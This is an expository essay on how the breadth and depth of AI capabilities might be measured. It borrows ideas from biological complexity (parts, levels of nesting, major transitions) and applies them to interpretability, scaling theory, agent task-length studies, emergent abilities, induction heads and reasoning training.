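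Finding a circuit can also reveal a weakness that test scores have missed. Another of the team's circuits tracks how deeply lists in code are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that the signal should weaken as the text got longer, and both their model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists.

Later work extends the approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

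These results show that a language model can have separable parts, but not that frontier models do. The separation comes from an unusual kind of training, which makes a model less capable for its size. Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the frontier. They have found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest Llama model in the table has 405 billion parameters. They have started to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

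The team chose 20 tasks and found a circuit for each, so counting those circuits would only give the number of tasks. The count would be a useful proxy only if researchers could find circuits without deciding beforehand what they are for. Gao and colleagues hope this will be possible in sparse models, where each component has few connections to trace.

### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer the best theoretical reason to expect that skills can be counted. They wanted to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while some abilities appear suddenly. They propose that models learn indivisible units, called quanta, which might be facts, procedures or other basic skills. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. A few quanta are useful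 all the time, and very many are useful only rarely.

In the mathematical version, the probability that a given prediction needs the quantum ranked *k* is

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(*α*+1))

Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that learning it reduces the loss (the error in predicting the next word) from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still has the higher loss whenever it needs one of the others. Its average loss above the minimum is therefore

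*L* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral of *k*^(−(*α*+1)) from *n* to infinity gives *n*^(−*α*)/*α*, so the excess loss is proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters can hold about *N*/*C* of them, and its excess loss is proportional to *N*^(−*α*). Researchers observe this kind of smooth power law, which here consists of many small jumps.

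A similar argument applies to training data. If a model needs a certain number of examples that use a quantum to learn it, the number of quanta learned from *D* examples grows as *D*^(1/(*α*+1)). The excess loss then falls as *D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)), more slowly than it falls with the number of parameters.

If the theory is right, parameter count is a good proxy for the number of skills among models trained in the same way on plenty of data. But nobody could reliably work out the number of skills from the loss, because the result is very sensitive to *α*. Michaud and colleagues measured *α* at about 0.083 in one family of language models, which means that a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. With an earlier estimate they cite, 0.076, it needs about 9,100 times as many.

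The team first tested the theory on artificial data. They made 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each one, a network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. Small networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works on data with the right structure, but the team had designed this data to have that structure.

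The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss followed a power law for the six smallest models but not for the seventh. For most words, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these words depend on several quanta, as many biological traits depend on several genes. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps look just like a smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* is discrete.

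They also looked for the quanta directly, by taking 10,000 words that the smallest Pythia model had predicted correctly and grouping those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the theory predicted a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. The difference is within the uncertainty, but that is at least 0.2, so this is only a rough check. The grouping also doesn't show how many quanta the model has, because the team chose the number of groups, just as researchers choose the size of a dictionary.

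Later work partly supports the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of adding parameters well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. The paper offers an alternative in which some skills start to develop when others are complete. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills build on one another in this way, it is unclear whether a combined skill should count as a new unit. McShea had much the same problem with nested functions.

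It is also unclear whether sudden improvements reflect discrete units. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work in which sorting examples into groups revealed breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. But *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that built up internal features gradually before their scores on the whole task suddenly jumped.

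The theory can be useful even if nobody counts the quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula in which parameters and data jointly limit how many skills a model learns. This would explain why making a model larger helps less when there is little new text to train it on.

### Listing abilities from outside

Another approach is to list abilities without looking inside the model, which is close to counting functions directly. Zhou and colleagues did this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of questions rated on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. The abilities come mainly from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI.

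Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a written description and three examples. The levels are meant to reflect how rare the required ability is among people. At level 3, for instance, a group of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters on a sample of the questions.

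A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike a percentage score, this figure should stay about the same if someone adds harder questions to the test.

To test whether the ratings could predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored each predictor by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. They compared the predictors with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question. The supplement to the *Nature* version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues,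 2026) adds comparisons with several simpler sets of ratings.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

ADeLe predicts well, and it holds up better than the trained language model on unfamiliar material. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts its accuracy on new tasks at about 88%, but that figure seems to be the score of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On entirely new benchmarks, the full set of ratings beats a single judgement of difficulty by only about 0.05. Prediction on those benchmarks was also worse for OpenAI's o1 (0.71) than for the less capable GPT-4o (0.83). Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the test had too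 few very hard questions. That shortage would matter even more for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than any they tested.

Some of the predictive power doesn't come from abilities. A predictor scored 0.74 on familiar tasks using only how long and unusual each question was and how hard its answer was to guess.

ADeLe handles one of McShea's difficulties better than counting parts does, because it measures how well a model performs each function. But it does not measure how many functions a model has. It rates every model on the same 18 scales, and six of the ratings predict almost as well as the full set. The *ADELE technical blog* presents this fixed list of abilities as an alternative to factor analysis, which infers abilities from patterns in test scores. Because the list is based on humans and other animals, it may leave out abilities peculiar to language models, just as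 McShea worried that people would overlook the functions of a clam. Good predictions on existing benchmarks are little evidence against this, since people also wrote the benchmarks and may have missed the same abilities.

### What a count could tell an evaluator today

An evaluator with access to a model's activations could probably learn something by comparing two versions of the model. If the evaluator used the same autoencoder settings for both, a feature that appeared only in the newer version might be a sign of a new ability. It could also be an accident of the autoencoder's training, so the evaluator would need to retrain the autoencoder and then test the ability directly. A known circuit can also suggest where a model will fail, as it did with the long lists.

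A count could not currently show that one company's model has more abilities than another's, or how fast the total is growing. A model with 10% more features might be more capable, or its autoencoder might just have split the same information more finely. The count would also leave out any ability that comes from tools or from several copies of the model working together.

A better test of the proxy would apply one fixed counting procedure to many models and check whether those with more kinds of parts can do a wider range of tasks. McShea made a similar comparison between free-living cells and cells inside animals. Until someone runs this test on language models, there is little reason to treat the number of features or circuits as a measure of how much a model can do.

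## Counting levels of organisation

Biologists' other main measure of complexity is nesting depth, the number of levels of parts within wholes. Unlike a count of parts or features, it takes account of how the parts fit together. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, compares this nesting to packing a dozen eggs into a carton and then several cartons into a box.

McShea's scale has four main levels. A bacterium is at the bottom. A eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus, is one level up because it arose from an association of bacteria. A multicellular individual, such as a cat, is a level above that. A closely integrated colony of multicellular individuals is at the top. The bryozoans whose parts McShea and Venit counted live in such colonies.

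### When a group counts as a new whole

The scale needs a test for when a group counts as a higher-level unit, because a clump of cells is not automatically an organism. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, suggests measuring how unified a group is by the number of interactions among its members, weighted by their strength. Correlations between the members can stand in for the interactions. He deliberately leaves function out of this measure, as he does in his definition of a part.

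McShea's later work also considers how much the members of a group differ. The first multicellular organism was probably a collection of identical cells attached to each other. Corals and bryozoans both form colonies, but the members of a coral colony are nearly all alike. A bryozoan colony has several kinds of members, and even something equivalent to tissues and organs, so it ranks higher. *The hierarchical structure of organisms* (2001) turns this into a scale on which levels reflect layers of nesting and sublevels reflect how unified the top layer is. Each main level has three sublevels, according to McShea's conference abstract *Three Provocative Patterns in Hierarchical Evolution* (2001).

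An organism's total number of levels is hard to count because its parts go down to atoms and it belongs to larger systems such as ecosystems, with no obvious place to start or stop. McShea avoids this problem by treating all animals as having the same number of levels up to the individual and comparing only the levels above that. Potochnik and McGill doubt that nature divides into discrete, universal levels.

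McShea's dates for the first strongly unified organisms at each level are approximate, and come from fossils known in 2001:

| Level | First appearance (years ago) | Wait since previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 3.5 billion | – |
| Eukaryotic cell | 2.0 billion | 1.5 billion years |
| Multicellular individual | 600 million | 1.4 billion years |
| Integrated colony | 480 million | 120 million years |

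Three waits between new levels are too few to establish a rate. *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* (McShea and Changizi, 2003) used a finer scale and found that new levels arose faster and faster until the early Phanerozoic, the eon that began about 540 million years ago. The trend may then have slowed or stopped. In 2001, McShea had advised treating the data sceptically.

New levels seem to have made new kinds of organism possible. Heim, Payne and colleagues compiled the sizes of organisms from 11,172 living genera in *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life* (2017). A typical single eukaryotic cell has several million times the volume of a typical bacterium, and a typical multicellular organism has over 100,000 times the volume of a typical single eukaryotic cell. Most of the growth in maximum size over the history of life came with these two new levels, not from trends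 within a level. But the size ranges overlap a great deal. The largest bacterium has about a million times the volume of the smallest multicellular organism, so a new level raises the limit on size without making every organism at that level large.

### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) explains why depth might matter for building anything complicated. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whoever answers has to put down the unfinished piece, which falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it when he is interrupted. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, then joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

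If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch in only about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but about nine in ten of his attempts at a unit succeed (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

His estimate is rough. To add *n* parts in a row without interruption, when each addition fails with probability *p*, a watchmaker needs on average

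((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*

additions. That is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's units, or 1,174 per watch, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. The difference hardly affects the argument. Simon himself says not to take the number seriously for evolution, where he expects the model to understate the advantage of hierarchy. His conclusion is that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms there are along the way.

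### Combining skills into longer structures

Simon's and McShea's ideas suggest a good argument for measuring depth in AI, though neither wrote about language models. A model may be able to read code, write a test and interpret an error message. To fix a bug in a large program, it has to do these things repeatedly and use the result of each step in the next. Two models with the same skills could differ greatly in how long they can keep this up, and a count of skills would not show the difference.

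Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of combination in *Skill-Mix*. They drew several skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular kind of logical argument, at random from a list and asked a model for a short text on a given topic that showed all of them. GPT-4, then a leading model, did reasonably well with five skills at once. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so GPT-4 had probably not seen most of these combinations in training. Some models also did worse than their positions on popular leaderboards suggested.

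In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five, and at combining skills left out of that training. Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a separate ability. These experiments provide less evidence about depth, though, because a metaphor and a logical argument can appear in the same short text without either depending on the other.

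Long chains of steps are a harder test. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

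A model that gets 99.9% of single steps right can complete chains ten times as long as a model that gets 99% right. On a benchmark of single steps, their scores look almost equal, and a few flawed questions could hide the gap. Depth may therefore keep rising after ordinary scores have saturated.

Hora's method helps here too. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate per step tests its work after every ten steps, and redoes those ten steps once if the test fails. If the test catches every error and the second attempt is independent of the first, the model's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 91%. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold would have about the same effect. A saved file that passes its tests, or a lemma that a proof checker accepts, corresponds to one of Hora's stable units. A long task is therefore much easier in a field where checking intermediate results takes little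 effort.

### Ord's half-life and the independence assumption

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results that Kwa and colleagues had collected on research-engineering tasks. He found that a very simple model explains how success falls with task length. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

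*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord's model avoids the question of what counts as a step. Someone who merges every two steps into one changes a 99% success rate to 98% without changing the agent, but the length of a task in human time stays the same.

An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 93% of six-minute ones. For a 99% chance of success, the task could be only about 52 seconds long. The edition of the essay from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that this pattern may arise because a task consists of many steps and failing at any of them can end the attempt. It also notes that, under this model, an agent that has worked successfully for an hour is as likely to get through the next hour without failing as it was to get through the first.

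Ord has since changed his mind, after Gus Hamilton fitted a model that allows the failure rate to change during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that the failure rate per minute probably falls as the task continues. In Hamilton's model, the exponent *t*/*T* becomes (*t*/*T*)^*K*, and a value of *K* below 1 means that the failure rate declines.

A third possibility involves no chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The essay argues that this approach explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. The three models compare as follows, with *K* set to 0.6 purely for illustration:

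| Task length, as a multiple of *T* | Constant failure rate | Declining rate (*K* = 0.6) | Chess-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 20% |

On long tasks, the declining-rate and chess-style models give almost the same results, although only one of them assumes that failures happen during the task. Good performance on longer tasks may therefore mean that an agent can sustain longer chains of steps, or that it can solve harder problems, which also take people longer. To measure depth, an evaluator would need tasks that get longer without their individual steps getting harder.

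Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each model got a table of words and numbers, and each turn it had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. Larger models kept going for much longer, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single turn. So the test showed differences in depth between models with the same basic skills.

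It also found that the steps were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but the problem disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. GPT-5, one of these, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

Ord's failure rate falls with task length, even though accuracy within a run can get worse. One reason may be that agents working on real tasks can often notice and repair an error, which they had little chance to do in the running total. But the rate can also fall without any recovery, because some tasks suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent never recovers from an error, and its chance of making one at each step is 0.1% on half its tasks and 1.9% on the other half. It completes about 53% of 100-step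 tasks and 34% of 400-step tasks, compared with 37% and 2% if every task had the average error rate of 1%. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are ones that suit it. The overall failure rate declines although the rate within each task is constant, so the decline on its own is weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

Correlated failures also make retries less useful. The 91% figure for redoing failed blocks is based on a second attempt being as likely to succeed as the first. If half the failed blocks would fail every time, perhaps because the model misunderstands the problem, the figure drops to about 60%. Asking another copy of the same model to check the work may not help much, since it could easily share the misunderstanding.

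### A model, a model with tools or a team

It also matters whether an evaluator measures the chain of a model alone, a model with tools such as a web browser, or a team of agents. In biology, a new level forms when individuals that could live separately become parts of a larger individual. By that standard, a team of agents might add a level, but giving a model a browser only adds parts, because the browser was never an agent.

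McShea's test of integration could help to decide, because a group passes if its members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. The members can be far apart, like people on a conference call, and the group doesn't have to last. McShea counts four people talking at a cocktail party as a part of the party, even if they will all be talking to someone else ten minutes later.

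Suppose an evaluator runs 100 copies of a model on the same question and takes the most common answer. The copies never communicate, so they do not form a new whole. If the agents exchange drafts and revise their work in response, they begin to pass the test. If some write code, others test it, and subgroups handle whole components, the team resembles a bryozoan colony with specialised members and organs. An agent that takes most of its instructions from a person outside the team would weaken the case, because the boundary drawn around the team would then be in the wrong place.

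Agent teams are easier to study than fossils in one respect, because their operators can record every message and shared file. But McShea's suggestion of using correlations as a stand-in for interactions would be misleading here. Copies of one model tend to behave alike because they have the same weights, even if they never communicate. A better test would be to alter one agent's output and measure how much the other agents' behaviour changes.

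Passing the test would not show that a team is capable, because the test leaves function out. A tightly connected team could spend its time exchanging errors. Evaluators would have to measure integration and performance separately and check whether they rise together. McShea expects some correlation in organisms, but not a perfect one, because a whole probably needs some independence among its parts to function.

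Whether evaluators measure single models or teams can change the apparent rate of progress. If an evaluator compares an old model working alone with a new one working in a team, the difference reflects both better models and better organisation. Running the old model in the new team would separate the two effects. The choice of unit can even reverse the trend. McShea reports that larger and more unified insect colonies, which have more castes, also have smaller individuals, and that the members of each caste typically have fewer behaviours. Some workers have no ovaries. Someone who tested only single ants might conclude that abilities were being lost, even though the colony was gaining them. The same could happen with AI if developers began to train narrow models to work only in teams.

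### Breadth

A bryozoan colony is one level deeper than a cat on McShea's scale. People are no deeper than cats unless they count as parts of a society, and McShea thinks bryozoans are more committed to social life than humans are. He never claimed that deeper organisms are more sophisticated, so he does not see this as a problem, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants to use depth to measure how much a system can do.

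Organisms with the same depth can also have very different abilities. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate 'complexity space'* notes that the brains of all four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants have the same basic components. Yet a shrew's brain has about 10 million neurons and a human's about 16 billion. More depth doesn't reliably bring more variety of shape either. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* compares the shapes of organisms at different levels and finds a notable increase in variety only between bacteria-like cells and single eukaryotic cells.

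Depth can increase while the number of kinds of parts falls. McShea compared free-living cells with cells inside larger organisms and found an average of 5.5 kinds of parts in free-living cells, 2.8 in animal cells and 2.4 in land plant cells, not counting a standard set that he assumed nearly all the cells had. Human red blood cells have lost all their internal structures. McShea's explanation is that selection removes parts a cell no longer needs, though he acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for this.

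An AI model that could add numbers correctly for a million steps would have great depth and almost no breadth. Another model might have thousands of skills but lose track after combining three. The number of possible combinations depends on both depth and breadth. With 100 skills, a model that can combine five at a time has about 75 million possible sets. If it can combine only four, it has 3.9 million, and if it can combine five but has only 50 skills, it has 2.1 million. These totals show how much an evaluator would miss by recording only the length of the longest chain, though they are not counts of abilities, because most of the sets would be useless or nearly the same as others.

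## Marking major transitions

An organism gains a level only when a new kind of whole appears, and biologists have long treated some of these events as turning points in the history of life. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named these turning points major transitions. Their list also included several events that added no level, such as the origin of sex. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the original eight transitions. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* for a narrower definition that would keep only five.

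| Before | After | Counts under Okasha's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | Multicellular life | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies | Yes |
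| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

The list is mixed because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described a transition in two ways. Under what could be called the information criterion, a transition is a change in how living things store and pass on information. For example, DNA took over from RNA as the store of genes, and language let people pass on knowledge that genes don't carry. Under the individuality criterion, things that once reproduced on their own can then reproduce only as part of a larger whole. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have since moved to the nucleus of the host cell, so a mitochondrion could hardly go back to living alone.

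Szathmáry revised the theory in 2015. His new list has seven transitions, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, and runs from protocells (replicating molecules in compartments) to human societies with language. He kept both criteria and divided each transition into the formation of the new unit, its maintenance and its later evolution.

### Whether the list describes one kind of event

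Critics say the original list lacks theoretical unity. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives human language as an example. Language changed how people pass on information, but it fails the individuality criterion because people did not merge into a larger organism.

Another complaint is that biologists choose the events in hindsight. Okasha cites McShea and Carl Simpson's worry that the category can include any event an author considers important. Other lists suggest the worry is justified. Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include sight and warm blood, while Eugene Koonin's six transitions include viruses and the major groups of prokaryotes. Only the origin of eukaryotes appears on both lists and on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's. Some of the disagreement is to be expected, since Lane was listing inventions rather than transitions.

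Szathmáry replies that having two criteria is a "feature not a bug", because new kinds of individual often depend on new ways of passing on information. In an animal, a dividing liver cell has to produce more liver cells, so it must pass on which genes are active as well as the genes themselves. An insect colony needs signals and social learning to work as a unit.

Okasha accepts that the two kinds of change may be linked, but would still define a transition by individuality alone. He finds the idea of a "way" of passing on information too vague, and thinks the events on the narrower list are more likely to resemble each other. That seems right for biology. If the link is a fact about evolution, biologists can study it more easily when they define the two kinds of change separately.

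The narrower definition is less useful for measuring capability. Under it, counting transitions would be nearly the same as counting levels of nesting, and language would not count as a transition, even though it probably did more than anything else to extend what people can do.

### Transitions in cognition

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) develops a version of the idea for nervous systems. Earlier proposals had picked out particular abilities, such as language or imagination. Barron and colleagues see a dilemma in this. If an ability was useful when it first appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it, and it needs no special category. If it became useful only later, its origin is unexplained, because evolution can't select for future usefulness. This approach also tempts people to choose whatever abilities make humans unusual.

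They look instead for changes in how information flows through the nervous system and propose five types of architecture, each of which made new kinds of learning possible.

| Architecture | Examples | Flow of information | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish | Local links between sensing and movement, with no brain | Getting used to a stimulus, simple associations |
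| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining different senses, coordinating a complex body |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops that return outputs to earlier stages | Working memory, linking events separated in time |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Several loops running in parallel and interacting | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
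| Reflective | Humans | The brain can represent and change its own flow of control | Learning how to approach a task, new uses of language |

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change spread because it did an existing job more efficiently. A network with loops can send a signal through the same cells again, instead of needing a new layer of cells for every extra step of processing as a network without loops does. Loops might therefore have spread because they saved energy. The first animals to have them may have had no new abilities, but their descendants could evolve working memory.

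Two organisms on either side of a transition may therefore have much the same abilities now, yet differ greatly in what their descendants can come to do. This is the best reason for wanting more than task scores. Suppose one network has five layers and another has a single layer that it uses five times. On problems that need up to five steps, they may get identical and accurate scores. With more time, the looped network can attempt a problem that needs 20 steps, while the other would need 15 more layers. Scores on the short problems would not show this difference, which anyone forecasting what the next versions could do would want to know.

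Barron and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is speculative, because brains do not fossilise. Claims about potential are also hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the benefits have yet to appear. An evaluator who applied the idea to AI models would therefore need evidence of potential that doesn't depend on waiting, such as a known change in internal structure or a difference in how much two models gain from the same extra training. Barron and colleagues say that their notion of architecture could apply to other information-processing systems, but they do not apply it to language models.

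### Sudden jumps in scores

The best-known candidates for transitions in AI are abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion.

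*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose the answer has five digits and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. As that chance rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77%. The test score therefore rises slowly at first and then sharply, even though the model improves steadily on individual digits.

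When the team scored GPT-3's answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the jump became a smooth improvement. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, both of which can hide gradual progress. The team also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

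Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that strict scoring hides gradual gains. Even so, the jumps matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. If a company can use a model only when its answers are fully correct, the model may become useful quite suddenly. But a jump in scores alone is poor evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

Later work has found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring rules. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models many times from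 different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split clearly into successes and failures, and the proportion of successes rose gradually with model size. So an individual model can make a real jump even though the probability of the jump changes smoothly with size.

The argument over sharpness is only partly relevant to identifying transitions. Barron and colleagues stress that transitions need not be sudden, so a smooth curve would not rule one out. A sharp curve would not establish one either, because a model may suddenly learn to add without becoming better able to learn anything else.

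### Induction heads

Researchers understand the internal cause of one jump in AI well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how language models learn to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they traced much of this ability to pairs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

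Suppose a story mentions the name Okonkwo, which the model processes as two tokens, "Okon" and "kwo". One head, in an early layer, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "kwo" holds a record that "Okon" came before. When "Okon" appears again, a second head, the induction head, finds the position with that record and makes "kwo" a more likely prediction. This works for names that were not in the training data, because it depends on the repetition rather than the name.

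The mechanism normally needs at least two layers, since the second head uses the first head's output. Single-layer models did not develop it, but models with more layers did so early in training, within a fairly narrow window. At the same time, they became much better at using earlier text, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the curve of overall prediction error.

The team then altered the network so that a single layer could perform both steps. One-layer models now made the jump too, and models with more layers made it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small models after training also took away much of their ability to use earlier text. These results are good evidence of cause and effect in small models, but the paper's evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

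The emergence of induction heads resembles transitions in animal cognition fairly closely, though Olsson and colleagues do not make the comparison. The network gains an internal structure that lets it use information in the text in front of it, as well as information stored in its weights. Later research suggests that this structure also helps other abilities develop. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that when a model learns a task from a few examples, it relies mainly on a different type of head, which represents the task itself. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn.

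Even so, induction heads would not help an evaluator compare today's leading models, because nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that generally forms these heads early in training. The jump also happens within the training of one model, so it is more like a stage in an animal's development than a change between generations. The transition in Barron and colleagues' sense might be the design of the transformer, which made the heads possible.

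### Training models to reason

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported that this training raised one model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, but each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the comparison with loops in a brain is natural. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses mathematically what this adds. Without intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems that need a limited depth of computation. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the problem, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that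 an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. That is a large change in what is possible, though the proof does not show that training will find the solutions.

However, the loop existed long before reasoning training. GPT-2, released in 2019, already fed its own words back into its input. Wei and colleagues noted that asking a model to write out its steps tended to help only at around 100 billion parameters. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model with large-scale reasoning training, in 2024. If these models went through a transition of the kind Barron and colleagues describe, it probably began with the loop rather than with the training that later made use of it. Anyone comparing the scores of early language models would have had little reason to think the loop mattered.

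It is also unclear how far the training adds new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 70% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem before training.

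Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for longer and on more varied problems, and it solved some that the original model never did, however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible, since short training may mostly improve reliability while longer training also extends what a model can do. Greater reliability can also extend what a model can do, because it lets the model complete longer chains of steps.

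### AI that helps to build its successors

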